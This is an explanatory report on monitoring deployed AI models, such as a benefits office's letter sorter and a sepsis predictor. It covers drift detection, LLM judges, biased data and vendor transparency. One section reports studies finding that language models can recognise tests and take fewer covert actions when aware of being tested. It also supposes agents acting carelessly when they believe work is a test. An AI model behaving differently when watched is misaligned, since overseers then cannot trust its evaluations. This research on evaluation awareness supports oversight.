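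This method assumes that the model is well calibrated, meaning that it is right about 92% of the time when its confidence is 92%. Klaise and colleagues warn that models typically are not, and that they can be overconfident about inputs unlike their training data. The estimate is therefore least reliable when the inputs change, which is when the office most needs it. If 1,000 letters of a new kind arrive, and the sorter has 99.5% confidence in them but gets 15% wrong, the office will expect five errors and get 150.

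Calibration can also get worse over time. Guan and colleagues describe a study of seven models that predicted acute kidney injury over nine years. The models continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before, but their probabilities became less accurate, partly because the rate of injury changed. They also give the example of a model from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, which may underestimate the risk in a hospital where 20% do.

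An office could recalibrate the probabilities with a few hundred checked letters, but it would have to repeat this after each change. The vendor may not disclose the probabilities. In the May example the probabilities would not help, because the model would assign its outdated answers the same probabilities as when those answers were correct.

### D3M: disagreement between similar models

Many models can fit the same training data about equally well. They usually agree on familiar inputs and are more likely to disagree on inputs that the training data cover poorly. An increase in disagreement can therefore signal that a model has become less reliable.

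Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use this idea in a method called D3M, short for Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring. It has three steps:

1. Developers train the model with a final layer that represents a range of plausible settings instead of a single one.
2. They take a batch of held-out inputs similar to the training data and draw 5,000 alternative sets of predictions from that range. They record the largest share of the batch on which any alternative differs from the main model. Repeating this for 1,000 batches shows how large the maximum disagreement normally is.
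3. Once the model is in use, the monitor calculates the same maximum for each new batch. It raises an alarm if the result is higher than 90% of the values from the second step.

The second and third steps require no correct answers. If nothing has changed, about 10% of batches should cause a false alarm.

The researchers tested D3M on three datasets where they knew that performance falls: heart disease records from hospitals not used in training, a newly collected set of everyday images, and tissue images from a new hospital. It detected the decline this often:

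| Inputs in a batch | Heart disease | Everyday images | Cancer in tissue images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 45% | 93% |
| 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| 100 | 93% | 91% | 100% |
| 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

A test for changed data can miss a harmful change. With 50 of the everyday images, five such tests detected the decline only 4% to 12% of the time, about their expected false-alarm rate. Detectron, an earlier method based on disagreement, detected it 83% of the time, somewhat more often than D3M, but it needs the original training data and has to fine-tune models during monitoring.

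Results for small batches varied widely. For heart disease with 50 inputs, the standard deviation between runs was 33 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the procedure until they had ten runs in which false alarms stayed below 10% on held-out data, and the table includes only those runs. This is a reasonable way to use D3M, since an organization could apply the same filter before launch, but an organization that skips the filter should expect worse results.

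They also used hospital records of more than 200,000 patients to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on records from before 2018 lost little or no accuracy through 2021, and D3M raised few false alarms. They trained another model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with a growing share of patients over 85. Its performance clearly fell, and both D3M and the other methods detected the drop.

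The mathematical guarantees apply to an idealized version of D3M that searches all the alternative models, while the real version only samples them. They cover tasks with two possible answers and assume that the correct answer for a given input never changes, so they exclude the May example. Under these assumptions, and with enough training data, the false alarm rate is close to the chosen level. Detection is guaranteed only if the largest possible disagreement is greater on the new data than on the old. This condition can fail if the main model is poorly trained, and the chance of detection may then be barely higher than the false alarm rate, however many inputs the monitor checks.

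Only someone who can train the model can add D3M's special final layer, so the vendor would have to do it for the office. The office's 10,000 letters a month make 50 batches of 200, so a 10% false alarm rate means about five false alarms a month. An alarm doesn't include an error rate, so the office would still have to check letters before deciding whether to keep the model.

### The Ensemble Monitoring Model

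Without the vendor's help, a customer can run other models on the same task and measure how much they disagree with the vendor's product. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* for a commercial product that detects bleeding in the brain on CT scans. The product gives only a yes or no for each scan and indicates which slices are suspicious. Their Ensemble Monitoring Model (EMM) consists of five other models, which they trained on 18,370 labeled scans. The more of the five agree with the product, the more confidence a radiologist can have in its answer.

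In the preprint of May 2025, they tested the EMM on 2,919 scans, 1,315 of which showed a bleed:

| | Product was right | Product was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

If radiologists had treated any disagreement as a warning, they would have been warned about 77% of the product's errors, but also about 36% of its correct answers. The product was wrong in 35% of the cases with some disagreement and in 8.5% of those with none. The counts imply that it missed 532 bleeds. In 117 of these, all five models gave the same wrong answer, usually because the bleed was very small. The researchers worry that such unanimous errors could give clinicians false confidence.

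To reduce false alarms, they set stricter limits. A positive result led to a warning if no more than two of the five models agreed with it, and a negative result only if none did. They then calculated how many correct answers radiologists would review unnecessarily, and how much accuracy would improve if they corrected every error among the flagged cases. The result depended on how common bleeds were:

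| Patients with a bleed | False alarms, positive results | Relative gain in accuracy | False alarms, negative results | Relative gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.89% | 4.7% | 1.1% | 3.4% |
| 15% | 0.45% | 11% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| 5% | 0.14% | 38% | 1.4% | 0.41% |

*Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) concludes that false alarms about negative results often outweigh the gains where bleeds are rare. This conclusion gives an unnecessary review about the same weight as a corrected error. At 5%, radiologists do between three and four unnecessary reviews for each missed bleed they find. A hospital could reasonably accept that, since a second look takes minutes and a missed bleed can be fatal. The real benefit is probably smaller than the reported gains, which assume that radiologists never make a mistake on a flagged scan.

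The EMM needs labeled data to train its models, though it uses none while monitoring. Its performance differed by patients' sex, age and race. The office could build something similar by running a few other language models on its letters and sending clerks the letters on which those models disagree with the sorter. This would help find individual errors, but it would not reveal the May problem if all the models applied the old deadline.

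### Feedback from users

An organization can also count complaints and corrections. The number depends on how many errors occur, how many of them people notice, and how many of those they report. Suppose the sorter makes 200 errors a month, and people notice one in ten and complain about one in four of those. The office gets five complaints a month. If errors triple, it should get about 15, but it would also get 15 if errors stayed the same and a new online form made people three times as likely to complain.

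Complaints can track a model's performance only if the share of errors that people report stays the same. This share is often small (about 5% of ChatEHR's chat users gave any feedback), and it differs between kinds of error. A clerk will immediately notice a routine letter in the urgent pile, but an urgent letter in the routine pile may sit unopened for weeks.

The office can use random checks to estimate the share of errors that people report. If the checks suggest about 200 errors in a month with five complaints, people report roughly one error in 40. This figure is useful only until the complaints procedure or the mix of errors changes.

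### How well model judges agree with people

The office could use a second language model as a model judge. The judge could read all 10,000 letters, compare each with the current rules, and mark the sorter's verdict as right or wrong.

Researchers usually test a judge by how often it agrees with people, but this figure can be misleading when errors are rare. A judge that marked every verdict as right would agree with the office's clerks on 98% of letters and find no errors. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

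kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and the judge that finds no errors has a kappa of 0.

How closely LLM judges agree with experts depends strongly on the task. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured tasks such as extracting information from records, 0.64 to 0.79 for summaries and reports, and 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning about diagnosis or safety. Doctors agreed with one another only slightly better on those complex tasks, at about 0.57 to 0.73. Across 13 studies in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), agreement ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. Kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 in the ten studies that reported it.

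*HealthAdminBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on administrative work in health care, probably has the task closest to letter sorting. GPT-5.4 judged whether an agent had completed each part of a task, and it agreed with human reviewers 93.3% of the time, as often as the reviewers agreed with one another.

In law, *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports 88.3% agreement between the judge and human graders on questions about statutes. The human graders were two of the paper's authors, who had the official answers in front of them. In 10.8% of all cases the judge rejected an answer that they accepted, and in 0.9% it accepted one that they rejected, so its accuracy figure would have been about ten percentage points too low. Agreement was weaker on court judgments. In *AppellateGen* (2026), four legal experts reviewed 50 appeal cases, and kappa for the categorical prediction was 0.452. The paper calls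 this substantial, but it is moderate on the commonly used scale.

*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared judges with five experts on three scores. Exact agreement was 89% and 92% on two scores but 66.7% on the third, which had five levels. After adjusting for chance, all three results were within the range of agreement among the experts. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) found that a judge agreed with an individual expert about the quality of research reports 68% of the time, while two experts agreed 58% of the time. That comparison used only ten pairs of reports.

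Financial advice is another matter of opinion. In a small pilot for *Fund2Persona* (2026), a judge and a human evaluator preferred the same answer in a pair 78.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They chose the same market commentary as the best 52.7% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Ten of the 15 evaluators had investment experience but did not work in finance.

Where experts disagree, a judge can't agree closely with all of them, and there may be no single error rate to measure. Judges also have biases. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested whether irrelevant features, such as an answer's length or position, affected judges. The overall bias score was 35.2% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the least affected of the four judges compared here. Both models are old, and current ones may do better.

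Even a judge that agrees with people 93.3% of the time would lead the office to greatly overestimate the sorter's error rate. Suppose the judge is equally accurate on letters the sorter got right and on those it got wrong. It would find about 187 of the 200 errors in a month, but it would also mark about 657 of the 9,800 correctly sorted letters as errors. The office would estimate an error rate of 8.4% and might withdraw a model whose true rate is 2%.

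### Combining a judge with human checks

The office can correct this by having clerks check some of the letters too. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues published the method, called prediction-powered inference, in the journal *Science* in 2023. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies it to model judges and tests it on a public benchmark and in a live trial of a product. Counting an error as 1 and a correct verdict as 0, the estimate is:

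error rate = judge's average over all letters + average of (clerk's result − judge's result) over the checked letters

For example, suppose the judge marks 230 of 10,000 letters as errors, or 2.3%. Clerks check 200 of the letters at random and agree with the judge on 199. The judge marked the other letter as an error, but the clerk found none. The average difference is −1 ÷ 200, or −0.5 percentage points, so the corrected error rate is 1.8%.

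Because the checked letters are a random sample, the second part of the formula equals the judge's bias on average, with the opposite sign. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the judge is poor, but a poor judge makes it less precise. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives its variance for separate samples of n judged and m checked letters, which simplifies to:

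variance = p(1 − p) ÷ n + (d − b²) ÷ m

Here p is the share of letters that the judge marks as errors, d is the share on which the judge and the clerks disagree, and b is the judge's bias. With 10,000 judged letters, the first term is tiny. The second term gets smaller only if the clerks check more letters or the judge disagrees with them less often.

The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, shows how far the estimate typically is from the true rate. At an error rate of 2%, it is about 1.0 percentage point with 200 human checks and no judge. Adding a judge that disagrees with the clerks on 0.5% of letters reduces it to about 0.5 points. Without the judge, the office would need about 727 human checks instead of 200 to get the same precision. At $5 a check, the judge saves more than $2,600, minus the cost of running it.

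But a judge that disagrees with the clerks on 4% of letters increases the standard error to about 1.4 points, so the office would get a better estimate from the 200 human checks alone. At an error rate of 2%, this simple correction helps only if the judge disagrees on fewer than about 1.9% of letters. *HealthAdminBench*'s judge had a disagreement rate of 6.7%, although on a different task and on a sample with equal numbers of judge-labeled successes and failures.

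The remedy is to give the judge a weight, usually between 0 and 1:

error rate = clerks' average on the checked letters + weight × (judge's average over all letters − judge's average on the checked letters)

A weight of 1 gives the same estimate as before, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's results follow the clerks'. For three possible judges, the standard errors are:

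| Errors missed, out of 200 | Correct verdicts marked wrong | Disagreement | Standard error at full weight | Best weight | Standard error at best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 0.5% | 0.52 points | 0.86 | 0.50 points |
| 100 | 300 | 4% | 1.42 points | 0.23 | 0.93 points |
| 13 | 657 | 6.7% | 1.79 points | 0.22 | 0.89 points |

With the best weight, even the two weaker judges improve slightly on the 0.99 points from human checks alone. The judge in the last row disagrees with the clerks most often, but it is more useful than the one above it because it misses very few errors.

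*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) shows that for large samples, an estimate that uses the judge with a tuned weight is at least as precise as one that leaves the judge out. In its simulations, the average weight approached 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for an uninformative one. But the office has to estimate the weight from its own checks, and 200 letters will contain only about four errors. The guarantee may not hold for so few errors, so the office should set the weight using several months of checks. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) studies another correction and finds that a judge improves on human checks alone only for some combinations of judge accuracy and error rate.

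### Why people still have to check some letters

Without any human checks, the office cannot know the judge's bias, and judging more letters only makes a biased estimate look more precise. A small number of checks can also be misleading. If a judge disagrees with the clerks on 0.5% of letters, there is a 37% chance that 200 checks will contain no disagreement. An office using the usual formula would then treat the judge as perfect and calculate an interval of about ±0.3 points around the estimate. By the rule of three, 200 checks without a disagreement show only that the judge and the clerks disagree on less than about 1.5% of letters.

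The checks also have to be recent, because the judge, like the sorter, may be a hosted model that its vendor can change. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 took a radiology exam twice, several months apart, and chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. A correction based on March's letters may therefore be wrong for May's, even if the letters are similar.

In May, a judge whose instructions still contain the old deadline would approve all 500 newly urgent letters. Clerks who know the new rule would find the errors. At ten random checks a day, the office's CUSUM would raise an alarm after about 100 checks, or two working weeks. The clerks' corrections would show that the new errors all involved appeals.

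## When does a large amount of monitoring data still mislead?

The office's ten daily checks reveal the May problem because clerks pick the letters at random. Without random selection, even a huge number of checks can give the wrong error rate. A larger sample reduces random error, which is the chance variation between samples, but not bias, which pushes every sample in the same direction.

Suppose the office stops its random checks and checks a letter only when a clerk complains about how the model sorted it. The model still missorts 200 of the 10,000 letters each month. Clerks complain about 60 of these, and also about 98 letters that the model sorted correctly. The office could calculate an error rate from the complaints in two ways, shown here with 95% intervals:

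| Calculation | After one month | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found ÷ letters checked | 38% (31% to 46%) | 38% (36% to 40%) |
| Errors found ÷ all letters | 0.6% (0.5% to 0.8%) | 0.6% (0.56% to 0.65%) |

After a year, both intervals are narrower but no closer to the true rate of 2%. The second calculation is still off by 1.4 percentage points, and waiting longer won't reduce that error. A random sample of only 100 letters has a standard error of √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 100), also 1.4 points, so 100 random checks are about as accurate as a year of complaints covering 120,000 letters.

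### Four mismatches between data and claims

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, a position paper by Lin, Guo and colleagues, describes four ways in which accurate data can fail to support a claim about an AI system. In the office, they could look like this:

- The data measure the wrong thing. The number of letters that clerks move between piles depends on how many letters they open, as well as on how many the model missorts.
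- The data include no count of exposure, which is the number of opportunities for an error. A rise from 20 complaints to 30 means little if the mail also grew by half.
- The data come from different conditions. An error rate from a district with mostly typed letters may not apply to one with mostly handwritten letters.
- The data capture only some events, as when clerks check only the letters they complain about.

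The paper's main example is self-driving cars, for which the United States has several kinds of public data.

### Crash and disengagement data for self-driving cars

California has required companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report their test miles and disengagements. A disengagement occurs when the automated system gives up control or the test driver takes over. Dividing disengagements by miles accounts for how much each company drives, but the resulting rate does not measure safety. A cautious test driver who takes over early adds a disengagement and may prevent a crash. Companies also choose their own routes, so a low rate may reflect easy roads.

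The reports also omit a lot of driving. They exclude simulations, and companies do not have to report disengagements for cars operating under a deployment permit, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California*. A company's commercial service can therefore be missing from its disengagement rate. The department proposed replacing these reports with other measures, such as notices from police officers about traffic violations. It adopted new rules in April 2026, according to *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Comparisons between years before and after such a change have to account for differences in what companies report.

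Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has also required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports 797 crashes in six months for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. That count cannot show whether the cars are dangerous, because NHTSA does not require companies to report how many miles their cars drive. Many of the crashes are also minor bumps of a kind that human drivers rarely report. Waymo estimates on its Safety Impact page that 41% of its reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour.

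To make the federal data comparable for the study described in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) had to remove hundreds of duplicate records from 2021 to 2024. They also removed incidents in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road, or no real crash took place. They estimated that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes to the police. These included 64 crashes of Waymo cars without a human driver, over about 50 million miles.

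That comes to 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). If the 22% also holds for Waymo's driverless cars alone, counting every reported crash would give nearly 6 per million miles and make the same cars look more dangerous than human drivers. IIHS could not calculate rates for the other companies because they did not publish their mileage.

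Studies that adjust for mileage provide the strongest evidence of the three kinds. Lin and colleagues discuss one that covered 7.14 million miles of Waymo's driving. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas, with these results:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
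| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The benchmark uses crashes by human drivers in the same areas and on similar roads, weighted by where Waymo's cars drive. For crashes with any injury, it adds the estimated 32% that people never report to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the conclusion does not depend on it. The benchmark does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

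IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The agreement makes an error in Waymo's analysis less likely, but both analyses rely on crash reports and mileage from Waymo.

The results apply only where the company measured them, and the benchmark excludes freeways. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handle construction sites. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a news report from Arizona, notes that the federal data contained no Waymo crashes in Phoenix related to freeway construction. Someone who watched only crash counts there would have seen no reason for the pause.

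The right comparison also depends on the decision. Some critics cited by Infobae object that the average human-driven fleet includes old cars and distracted drivers, so comparing robotaxis with it mostly shows the benefit of automatic emergency braking. Average traffic is still a reasonable benchmark for a city that wants to know how robotaxis would affect its roads. A taxi company that could hire professional drivers and buy new cars needs a different benchmark, but Waymo says no public data exist for a comparison with taxis.

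Lin and colleagues' remedy is an "evaluation contract," a written statement of what a claim covers and what data would support it. It specifies the ability being evaluated, the exposure, the conditions, the method for recording events, and who controls the data and chooses the comparison. The idea is untested, but writing the contract before launch is useful because the organization can then record exposure from the start, and exposure may be impossible to reconstruct later. If the office deletes its scans without noting which letters were handwritten, it can never calculate March's error rate for handwritten letters.

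### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Follow-up appointments that keep patients out of the hospital can make a correct prediction look wrong, and such treatment can greatly distort a model's apparent performance. Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients as at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and 40 of them would develop it without extra treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 30 of the 40 cases. The hospital then records only ten cases and counts the 30 correct warnings as false alarms, so the model's precision appears to be 10% instead of 40%. The apparent precision would fall further if treatment improved and rise if antibiotics ran short.

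Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, analyze what a hospital can do about this. Leaving out the treated patients removes the effect of treatment on outcomes, but it leaves mostly low-risk patients, because doctors mostly treat those with a high predicted risk. The model's overall error rate among the remaining patients can then change just because doctors start to trust the model more. The researchers compare the problem to verification bias, which arises when doctors confirm a diagnosis in only some patients. The office has the same problem when it checks only letters that clerks complain about.

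Statisticians could instead give extra weight to untreated patients of the kind that doctors usually treat. This requires knowing how likely doctors were to treat each patient, which is hard to estimate while doctors' trust in the model is changing. If doctors treat nearly everyone at high risk, the few who go untreated would also have a very large effect on the result.

The researchers propose comparing untreated patients who have the same predicted risk. For example, the hospital would check whether the share of untreated patients with a predicted risk of 20% who fall ill stays the same over time. This gives valid results if either of two assumptions holds:

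- Among patients with the same prediction and the same other recorded characteristics, the treated and untreated patients would have had the same risk without treatment. This fails if doctors notice something that is missing from the records and treat the sicker patients.
- Doctors may use such unrecorded information, but the difference it makes stays constant. For instance, untreated patients might always have a risk five points below that of all patients with the same prediction. If the overall risk then rises from 20% to 25%, the risk among untreated patients rises from 15% to 20%, and the hospital can still detect the increase.

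The untreated patients' records alone cannot confirm either assumption. The team's tests used a CUSUM chart whose alarm limits adjust to changes in the mix of patients and to uncertainty about the model's initial accuracy. In simulations, the chart raised too many false alarms when it started with data from few patients, but its false alarm rate was close to the 10% target when it started with data from more.

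Too much trust in the model sometimes delayed detection. Detection took much longer when the patients with the highest predicted risk changed most and doctors treated nearly everyone above 50% predicted risk, because the affected patients were missing from the monitored data. When patients with the lowest risk changed just as much, trust made little difference. In another simulation, doctors began to rely more on unrecorded information just as the model got worse, which violated the second assumption and reduced the chance of detecting the decline by 30%.

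Feng and colleagues also applied the chart to records of 2,434 surgical patients and a model that predicted nausea and vomiting after anesthesia. The chart raised an alarm in late 2020 and suggested that the change had begun in May, during the COVID-19 pandemic. It could not distinguish between possible causes, which included new practices for giving anti-nausea drugs, a different mix of patients, and the virus itself. The alarm alone was also not strong evidence of a change, because the researchers had accepted a 20% chance of a false alarm.

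If a hospital expects changes mainly among patients whom doctors usually treat, it may need to collect additional data. It could withhold the model's recommendation from doctors for some randomly chosen patients, where this is ethical. The benefits office has an easier solution because a clerk can judge urgency from the letter itself, without waiting to see whether harm followed. The clerk should do this before seeing the model's output, to avoid simply agreeing with it.

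### When an average hides a failing group

The overall error rate can improve even while the model gets worse for every group. Suppose the office introduces an online form, and the number of handwritten letters falls:

| | Letters before | Errors before | Letters after | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 1,000 | 110 (11%) | 400 | 60 (15%) |
| Typed | 9,000 | 90 (1%) | 9,600 | 120 (1.25%) |
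| All | 10,000 | 200 (2%) | 10,000 | 180 (1.8%) |

The average falls because the harder letters now make up a smaller share of the mail. An office that tracked only the overall rate would conclude that the model had improved. To separate the two effects, it can apply the new error rates to the old mix of letters. Here, that gives an overall error rate of 0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 1.25%, or about 2.6%.

Waymo's average also combines very different results. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end crashes. Both figures count crashes regardless of who was at fault. According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that the aggregate figures on such dashboards can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents.

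Results for small groups can also mislead. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers' overall, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's later figures, based on 21 million miles in Austin, show 84% fewer injury crashes there. They cover a different period and kind of crash, so they do not refute the earlier result, but they suggest that a city should collect more data before acting on a difference as small as 4%. The office should choose in advance a few groups for which errors would be especially common or harmful, and check enough letters from each.

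### When a measure becomes a target

A useful measure can become misleading when someone has a reason to improve the number. This is often called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

For example, suppose clerks open every letter in the urgent pile immediately but rarely look in the "not urgent" pile. In a typical month they find 60 routine letters marked as urgent, while 140 urgent letters go unnoticed in the other pile. The office then promises the vendor a bonus for reducing the number of corrections. The vendor could earn it by raising the threshold for marking a letter as urgent:

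| | Before the bonus | After the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Routine letters marked urgent (clerks correct these) | 60 | 20 |
| Urgent letters marked "not urgent" (clerks miss these) | 140 | 240 |
| Total errors | 200 | 260 |

Corrections fall by two-thirds while total errors rise by 30%, and the new errors are the more harmful kind. This could happen without the vendor intending it, if the vendor tries several versions of the model and keeps the one with the fewest corrections. A bonus for clerks could have a similar effect if it led them to stop correcting letters.

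The number of corrections may have been a reasonable sign of the model's performance before the bonus, so its past agreement with the true error rate doesn't show that it is still reliable. Random checks of letters from both piles protect the office from being misled, provided the vendor can't predict which letters clerks will check and the clerks gain nothing from approving them. Similarly, a company that wants fewer disengagements could improve its cars, or it could tell test drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make the tests more dangerous.

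### Models that recognize tests

Results can also mislead if a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Fairly strong evidence shows that models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 language models 413 test conversations and 333 real ones, and asked up to five questions about whether each was a test. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a random test conversation a higher "test" score than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. Newer models did better in each of the three commercial model families, so models released since then may do better still.

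The models also mistook many real conversations for tests. In one part of the study, six models judged real coding sessions, and about half of their answers were "test." About 11% of the variation in the scores depended on which AI model took part in the session. The researchers attribute this mainly to differences in those models' writing style and partly to differences in the tasks users gave them.

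Other researchers look inside the model for signs that it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from real ones using a model's internal activity, with an AUROC above 0.7 for each of six models. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found similar internal differences and warns that models may easily identify current tests for deception as artificial.

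A model can recognize a test without behaving differently. Li and colleagues measured whether models could recognize tests when asked, not whether they noticed unprompted or acted on that recognition. Other work provides some evidence that recognizing a test can affect behavior. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware they were being tested. Li and colleagues also cite experiments in which models' safety-related behavior changed after researchers altered the internal signals linked to test recognition.

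This doesn't undermine the office's random checks, because the model sorts all the day's mail before anyone picks the ten letters to check. Nothing in a letter can indicate that a clerk will check it.

Suicide threats are too rare for random checks to find many, so the office might test the model by mixing invented ones into the normal mail. These are easier for the model to recognize as tests, because they may be tidier than real letters or all use the same fictional address. Real letters with the names changed would be harder to recognize. A sorter that reads one letter at a time probably doesn't treat test letters differently, but the office can check by comparing results on invented and real letters of the same kind. If the model does much better on the invented ones, the office should not rely on them to measure its performance, even if the only reason is that they are easier to sort.

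An agent that carries out tasks in many steps has more chances than a sorter to detect that an account or a customer is fake. It may then behave well because it is being tested, or carelessly because its actions have no real consequences. If it mistakes real work for a test, it could be careless with real accounts.

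## How far can an organization rely on the vendor's information?

The benefits office can measure the sorter's error rate without the vendor's help, but it may never find out why the rate changed, because only the vendor sees its own tests, faults at other customers, and changes to the model, its instructions or its servers. The vendor, in turn, does not see the office's letters, their outcomes or the consequences of each error.

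Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, describe a US emergency call center that had little information from its vendor. The center's tool for translating text messages to 911 is advertised as supporting 55 languages. The vendor built it on a Microsoft translation service. Staff said that Microsoft gave no access to the model or its training data and that the vendor gave them no evaluation data. In September 2025, two visitors had problems when they tried to text in their own languages, Arabic and Nepali. The tool handled only Modern Standard Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages. It read Nepali only in the Devanagari script, while most local Nepali speakers text in Latin letters. A local speaker could discover the script problem in minutes, but even excellent test results for Nepali in Devanagari would not have revealed it.

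### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-documented gap between a vendor's figures and a customer's results involves a model that predicts sepsis. Epic Systems makes record-keeping software that more than half of US hospitals use. It released the first version of the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported that the model ranked patients by risk with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, where guessing would give 0.5.

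In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's health system, 2,552 of them with sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalizations but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so doctors would have had to evaluate eight of them to find one case. The model identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not promptly treated with antibiotics, the patients it could have helped most.

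University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and excluded scores from after the intervention. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was not the clinically meaningful one.

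*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’* (University of Michigan, 2024) describes a later Michigan study of 77,000 patients, in which the model's AUROC depended on when its predictions were made. The AUROC was 0.87 with predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 with only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 with only those made before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model was picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. A hospital that wants an early warning needs the last figure, which is barely better than guessing.

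A hospital could have found the problem with a much smaller study. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.63 measured on 100 patients with sepsis has a 95% interval from about 0.57 to 0.69, which excludes Epic's lowest figure. Michigan admitted 100 patients with sepsis in less than two weeks.

Epic replied that customers could see the model's formula, inputs and accuracy figures, as Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported. Many vendors disclose less, but a hospital cannot tell from a formula how well the model will work on its patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other validations of the first version produced AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

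Epic released a second version of the model in 2022. It uses an international consensus definition of sepsis, and each hospital can train it on its own patients. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, and this time independent results were similar. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92. The second version did better than the first at every site.

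Even so, the hospitals needed local data to use it well. One health system needed an alert threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases, and another needed 37. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The study also excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count, because Epic considers scores unreliable at that stage. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so a threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases would catch only about 42% of all cases there.

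Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, tested the second version before deciding whether to use it. The model scored patients for almost six months without showing clinicians the results. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 for three common definitions of sepsis. With the definition Epic used for training, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for lactic acid, a test doctors use when they suspect sepsis.

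A silent trial like this one has two advantages over the vendor's figures: it uses the customer's own cases, and the model cannot influence the outcomes. But hospitals don't always act on such evidence. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organizations still used the first version.

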